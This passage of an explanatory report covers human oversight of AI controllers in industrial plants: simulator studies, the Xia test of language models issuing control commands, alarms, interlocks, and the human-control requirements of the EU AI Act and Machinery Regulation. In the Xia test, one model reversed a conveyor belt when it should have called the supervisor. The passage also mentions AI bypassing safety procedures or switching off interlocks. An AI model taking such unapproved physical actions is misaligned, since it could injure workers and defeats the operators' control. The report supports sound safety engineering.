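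*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the claimed trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and might have been too small. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

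These are good reasons not to treat the nuclear study as a refutation. But the meta-analysis relied mostly on students, and none of this research reproduces years of watching an AI that almost never fails. It is reasonable to expect some loss of awareness in a real control room, but these experiments don't show how many minutes that loss would add to a takeover.

AI can also help during a takeover. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group had ordinary alarms, a second had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, and a third had this system and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both, plus an AI that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the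 situation.

Two of the three faults affected the nitrogen supply that keeps a tank pressurized. In both cases, the group with AI reacted and restored the pressure significantly faster than the group with the same setup but no AI.

The third fault was harder. The cooling failed, the reactor began to heat up, and alarms flooded the screen. Participants could not repair the cooling from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a colleague in the plant would need to fix it. The group with AI acknowledged more alarms but did not make significantly fewer errors. Each of the two groups had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Filtering the alarms, which doesn't require AI, did significantly reduce errors in this scenario.

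In all three scenarios, the AI only gave advice, so the experiment shows how much AI can help when conventional automation fails, but not how people cope when the AI itself fails.

### Does the system call for help at the right time?

An operator responsible for 60 loops cannot watch them all, so the system has to alert them when they are needed. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) first reported a test of 100 control situations that is also included in Xia's thesis. In each case, a language model received a description of the equipment, the standard procedures and a log of recent events, and had to give the next command.

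The procedures covered 68 of the cases. The other 32 were exceptions, for which the model had no instructions. GPT-4o made no mistakes in the routine cases but got only 13 of the exceptions (41%) right before extra training.

Xia describes one exception in which a conveyor failed to move forward. The right answer was to alert the supervisor, but one of the models ran the belt backwards for two seconds, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. The explanation received 3 points out of 5 for plausibility.

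An operator standing next to the belt might also run it backwards, after checking what was stuck. But the model had only a log of events to go on, and if somebody's sleeve was caught, reversing the belt could injure them.

A supervisor on the loop could not have prevented this, because the movement took two seconds. A supervisor in the loop could have rejected the command, though a busy one might have approved it because the explanation was plausible.

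GPT-4o achieved a perfect score after extra training, but Xia and colleagues appear to have used the same cases for training and testing. The score therefore shows that the model could learn these answers, not that it could handle an exception it had never seen. Xia also warns in a thesis that such training changes a model's behaviour in every situation, so it is advisable only if engineers can describe the range of situations the model will meet. That is hard to do for exceptions. Xia and colleagues suggest that models scoring below 100% should propose actions for a human supervisor to approve.

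Xia's 2026 thesis repeats the 2024 results without testing a newer model. Current models are far more capable, so 41% is no longer a good estimate of how often they would choose the right command. In the newer test by Köhle and colleagues, a coordinating agent running on Gemma 4 found a way around a belt that had failed silently in all ten runs. But that challenge tested whether agents could solve the problem themselves, not whether they would call a person when they should.

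A test of how well a system calls for help has to count both the necessary calls it fails to make and the unnecessary calls it does make. Suppose a plant has 1,000 events a day, and 20 of them need a person. If the system calls the operator for 90% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, the operator gets 18 necessary calls and 49 unnecessary ones, and isn't told about the remaining two events that need a person. After a few weeks, the operator may start dismissing calls without reading them.

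### Earlier warnings and clearer displays

An earlier warning lets the operator notice a fault sooner. If the alarm on the smaller tank sounded at 45% instead of 20%, it would come after 1 minute rather than 6, and the operator would restore the water after 9 minutes, just in time. Honeywell's average of 5 to 10 minutes' warning, if it applied here, would also cover the missing 4 minutes.

However, if the AI is allowed to lower the setpoint to 30%, an alarm set at 45% would go off during normal operation. An alarm based on how fast the level is falling would work better. Engineers should also monitor the controller's output because, as Bainbridge pointed out, automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. If the tank has a slowly growing leak, the controller keeps the level at 50% by opening the valve further, from 34% to 50% and then to 70%. The level looks normal until the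 valve reaches its 80% limit.

Some warnings can also help the operator understand the fault. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which used a similar formaldehyde simulator, a support panel showed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. Such a panel is most useful for faults the designers expected.

Another way to save time is to show operators what the automation is doing. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components. They could not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures, which is closer to what an LLM agent does.

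### Practice on simulators

Training can restore the skills that operators lose by not using them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, giving them time on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. If a plant has already built a simulator to train its AI, its operators might be able to train on it too.

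No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. Training also requires the most investment for the most reliable systems, where it seems least necessary, because their operators get the least practice at work. A company that counts the hours its AI saves should subtract the hours its operators need in the simulator.

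### Adjustable autonomy

Under adjustable autonomy, the division of work between people and the system changes with the situation. This helps when a fixed division would give the operator too much to do in an emergency or too little on a quiet day. For example, the tank's AI might request approval during a normal shift but open the bypass by itself if nobody responds to an alarm within two minutes.

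To choose the right moment, the system needs information about the operator. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to estimate mental workload, and studies systems that adapt their assistance to it. Amazu and colleagues object that eye trackers and caps that record brain activity are too intrusive for daily use. They looked for warning signs in data that a control system can already record, such as how quickly operators react and how many alarms they acknowledge.

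Designers can also check in advance whether a division of work between driver and automation is safe. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) do this for a simplified driving task. They simulate a driver and reduce their behaviour to a small model. A program then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. An early alert may be enough if the driver responds, but the car has to brake itself if the driver doesn't. If the program finds no safe strategy, the designers have to learn more about the driver or let the automation do more.

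The guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the person. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to correct their model when a fuller simulation of the driver reveals a mistake, but they have not yet applied that step to the driving task.

### Shutdown without a person

Some faults develop too quickly for a person to respond, however early the warning or good the training. Bainbridge concluded that the response to failures that take only a few seconds must be automatic. She thought the plant should not be built if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

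In the tank example, an interlock could shut off the boiler's burner when the water level reaches 10%. It would work even if the operator was asleep or the AI had misread the situation, as long as it had its own level sensor and didn't depend on the AI. The drawback is that it would interrupt production, sometimes unnecessarily.

This solution works only if the process can stop safely. A boiler usually can, and although somebody still has to find the fault and restart it, they can take as long as they need. An aircraft in flight can't, and some chemical processes are expensive or difficult to stop suddenly. In those cases, Bainbridge suggested automating the most urgent actions and leaving the others to well-practised operators.

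## What human control do laws and safety standards require?

For some industrial AI systems, the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation require that a person can understand what the AI is doing, override it and stop it. Neither law requires a person to approve each action. An interlock, for example, can shut off a boiler's burner without anyone's approval. Whether the requirements apply depends more on what the system protects and what happens if it fails than on how autonomous it is.

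### The AI Act's low bar for autonomy

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, and it must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 of the Act's preamble describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

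The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that produces an answer from data someone typed in has enough autonomy, and so does an expert system that only makes recommendations. The Yokkaichi controller would therefore have had enough autonomy even during the six months when it only made recommendations.

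The tank's PID loop also has enough autonomy, but it isn't an AI system under the Act because it only carries out rules written by people, which doesn't count as inference. The self-tuning controller probably falls outside the definition too, since the European Commission excludes established methods such as linear regression and treats many years of use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The Commission does list reinforcement learning as an AI technique. A controller that is frozen after training qualifies just as one that keeps learning does, because the definition doesn't require adaptation after deployment.

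The guidelines also treat a "cumulative reward" that a developer has written as an ordinary objective for an AI system. So in EU law a system can have some autonomy even if people set its goals, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 requires an autonomous system to be able to change its goals. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Requiring only a little autonomy does little harm, because the definition only determines whether the Act can apply, and the Commission expects most AI systems to face no obligations under it.

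### Which industrial systems are high-risk?

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An industrial AI system can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the infrastructure it protects.

The product route covers products that EU law already regulates, including lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party safety assessment.

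In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

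An example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) shows how the two tests differ. An AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. An AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill. The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus. Its test is whether a failure "could" endanger people, while the amended Act's test is whether it "would", so the final guidelines may have to set a somewhat higher threshold.

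The infrastructure route covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft applies this route only to operators that a government has designated as "critical entities". So the same software could be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

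The draft's examples classify an AI that looks for anomalies in a power grid's stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not one that forecasts demand to optimise the grid if other systems handle the core safety functions. Predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline is also not high-risk if the existing safety systems keep working independently. Other examples are harder to reconcile. The draft counts detecting a situation that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function, yet it excludes robots that patrol a heating plant only to detect problems, because they can't intervene.

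The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses can be high-risk even if a human is involved. If Google's cooling AI had been a safety component, it would have been one both when it advised operators and when it took control.

### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

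- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The company using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. A supervisor on the loop can meet all these requirements without approving anything in advance.

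Article 14 sets no response time. The operator of the smaller tank had a bypass valve and permission to use it, but not enough time. A provider who installed only a stop button there could claim to have given the operator the power to intervene, but would find it much harder to argue that the operator could oversee the system *effectively*, so the provider would also need an earlier alarm or an automatic shutdown.

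### When the rules apply

None of these oversight duties is in force yet. The European Union postponed them in the Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

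| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's definition of an AI system |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the requirements for high-risk systems |
| 20 January 2027 | Most of the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment; matching requirements for machinery |

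Older systems may stay outside the requirements for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a controller before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This condition is hard to apply to software that changes often. Bouvier (2026), in *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, points out that updates can alter how an AI product behaves, which complicates its safety validation. The AI in the two commercial buildings retrained every day, and a lawyer could argue either that its design stayed the same or that retraining eventually changed it.

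By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The corresponding duties in the AI Act, possibly including those in Article 14, may then be limited for some products.

### Machines that learn and machines that move

The Omnibus took factory robots and other machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and directed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own rules will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

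The Machinery Regulation sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.

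The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body has to assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. But the testing company Intertek (2025) observes that the Machinery Regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving" in technical terms, and argues that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. The frozen controller is again a doubtful case, because its behaviour evolved during training but has not changed since. If the term covers only machines that keep learning in use, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the weights. Under a broader reading that includes anything machine learning has shaped, a camera system that stops a robot when somebody comes near would need the assessment even if it learned nothing new after training.

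Mobile machinery is considered autonomous if it has a mode in which its essential safety functions work throughout its travel and working area without an operator permanently interacting with it. This definition is close to the broad sense of autonomy but adds safety as a condition.

Such a machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, the machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. It has to stay within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is inactive. An unwatched warehouse robot that sends an alert when it needs help could comply, as long as the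 alert reaches someone who can stop it.

### Why the safety function is separate

Functional safety covers equipment that must act correctly to prevent an accident. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. These standards are not laws, but safety authorities commonly treat them as good practice.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 2, a function needed no more than once a year must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 of those occasions. Each higher level cuts the permitted failure rate tenfold.

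The tank shows why engineers keep such a function apart from the controller. Suppose control failures would run the tank dry once every ten years, and the interlock that should shut off the burner fails 1 time in 100. If the two fail independently, the boiler fires without water at a rate of

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ times a year}$$

or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the interlock uses the controller's own level sensor, and that this sensor causes 5% of the control failures. In those cases the interlock can't help, because it gets the same wrong reading. The rate becomes

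$$0.1 \times (0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1) \approx 0.006 \text{ times a year}$$

or about once in 170 years. Sharing one sensor has made the accident six times as likely.

This calculation is the same whether the controller is a PID loop or a neural network, but separating the interlock from the controller is more valuable when the controller is learned. Engineers can rarely say how often a learned controller will fail in conditions its training didn't cover. With an independent interlock, they can assume the controller fails fairly often and still show that the boiler is safe. They can also retrain the controller without retesting the interlock, as long as the new version doesn't trigger the interlock more often.

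The standards call for much more caution with AI inside the safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, considers AI more broadly and does not rule it out. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that is separated well enough that it can't affect one. It also classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards are enough, additional methods could fill the gaps, or no adequate methods are known. One solution it describes for AI-controlled equipment is a conventional, non-AI safety function.

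TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to provide those requirements.

### Guidance outside the EU's laws

The principles that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 are voluntary, but their advice on active control and language models leads to a similar division of work. CISA lists process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures among the main risks. An independent interlock protects against some of the consequences of drift, but not against an agent with permission to switch the interlock off, so the company also has to control what the agent can write to. CISA encourages owners to ask whether they need AI for the job, and to keep monitoring its performance after installation.

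In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety standard is binding on sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Before changing a process's technology or equipment, a company must assess the effect on safety, update its operating procedures and train the people affected. Replacing a PID loop with a learned controller would normally count as such a change. The standard therefore requires human work on configuration, even if nobody monitors the controller afterwards.

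Reliability testing of industrial AI agents was a topic at a forum during a Beijing industry conference in December 2026, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026). Such tests could give buyers some of the evidence that vendors rarely publish, but a forum does not require anyone to run them.

### Does mandatory oversight cause delay and error?

Companies can object that human oversight may make a good system slower or worse. Google's cooling AI can make 288 rounds of decisions a day. If someone had to spend one minute approving each round, the approvals would take 4.8 hours a day, and every change to the cooling would be delayed until it was approved. People can also misjudge a system that is working well, as in Yokkaichi, where nervous operators wanted to stop a controller that went on to complete its 35 days without trouble.

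The objection about delay is strong against a rule that requires approval for every action, but Article 14 does not require this. The European Commission says providers should consider a system's level of autonomy when designing oversight, and it does not set a maximum. It also gives examples of safety functions that act by themselves, such as a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person, where waiting for a supervisor's approval would defeat the purpose.

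The rules protect less well against human error. The Machinery Regulation limits the damage a remote supervisor can do by restricting the available commands and allowing them only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. Article 14 relies more on training and awareness of over-reliance, but the evidence on vigilance suggests that reminders to stay alert are unlikely to help much. It also presupposes that the system has a safe state to stop in. In Yokkaichi, pressing a stop button is safe only while the plant keeps people who can work the valves by hand.

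Legislators have responded more directly to complaints about cost. In the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. It gave companies more time to comply and reduced the number of overlapping rules.

### A learning controller on a European column

Suppose that in 2029 a company in Antwerp installs a controller like the one in Yokkaichi on a butadiene column. The controller is a new model that moves two valves to keep the liquid level steady and save steam.

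The controller uses reinforcement learning, so it is an AI system. Chemical production is not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure, and a distillation column is a pressure vessel rather than a machine. The Pressure Equipment Directive generally requires an outside assessment for a large vessel containing flammable gas, so the controller is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a vessel.

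The company might argue that the controller is part of the plant, not the vessel, since the directive does not cover equipment that a user assembles on its own site. This argument may not hold, because the European Commission says in its draft that software supplied separately, as an add-on or a remote service, can also be high-risk.

It is safer to look at what the controller does. Its purpose is efficiency, so the company next has to ask what happens if it fails. If it keeps heating the column when it should not, the pressure might climb from 4 bar to 6. A separate safety system with its own sensor then cuts off the steam, and if that system failed, a relief valve would open at 7 bar. The company loses a batch, but nobody is in danger, so the controller is probably not a safety component. To show this, the company would need evidence of how the system is built and how it can fail. But the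 draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, so a controller that drove the column to 6 bar every week might still count as a safety component.

The answer changes if the company removes the separate system and lets the AI decide when to cut off the steam. An AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown is one of the draft's examples of a safety component.

| | The AI saves steam; a separate system shuts the column down | The AI also decides when to shut the column down |
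|---|---|---|
| Status under the AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
| What a person must be able to do | Nothing specific under the Act, though safe operation still requires somebody who can take over the valves | Understand, monitor, override and stop the AI, as Article 14 requires |
| What may run without approval | Valve movements within the limits; the separate shutdown | Valve movements and the shutdown |
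| Main human work beforehand | Analyse failures; set limits; test the separate system | The same, plus the Act's risk management, documentation and conformity assessment |

Even in the first version, the company has to help its staff learn about AI, although the Act does not set a required level of knowledge. If the site holds enough butadiene, the EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents also requires a safety management system, with procedures for planning changes such as this one.

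In the second version, the company has to decide what "override" means during a shutdown. An operator who could cancel a shutdown might do so after three false alarms from the AI that month, even though the fourth alarm was real. A safer design would let the operator start a shutdown at any moment but not restore the steam until the pressure had fallen. Article 14 allows for this design because it requires only powers that are appropriate and proportionate.
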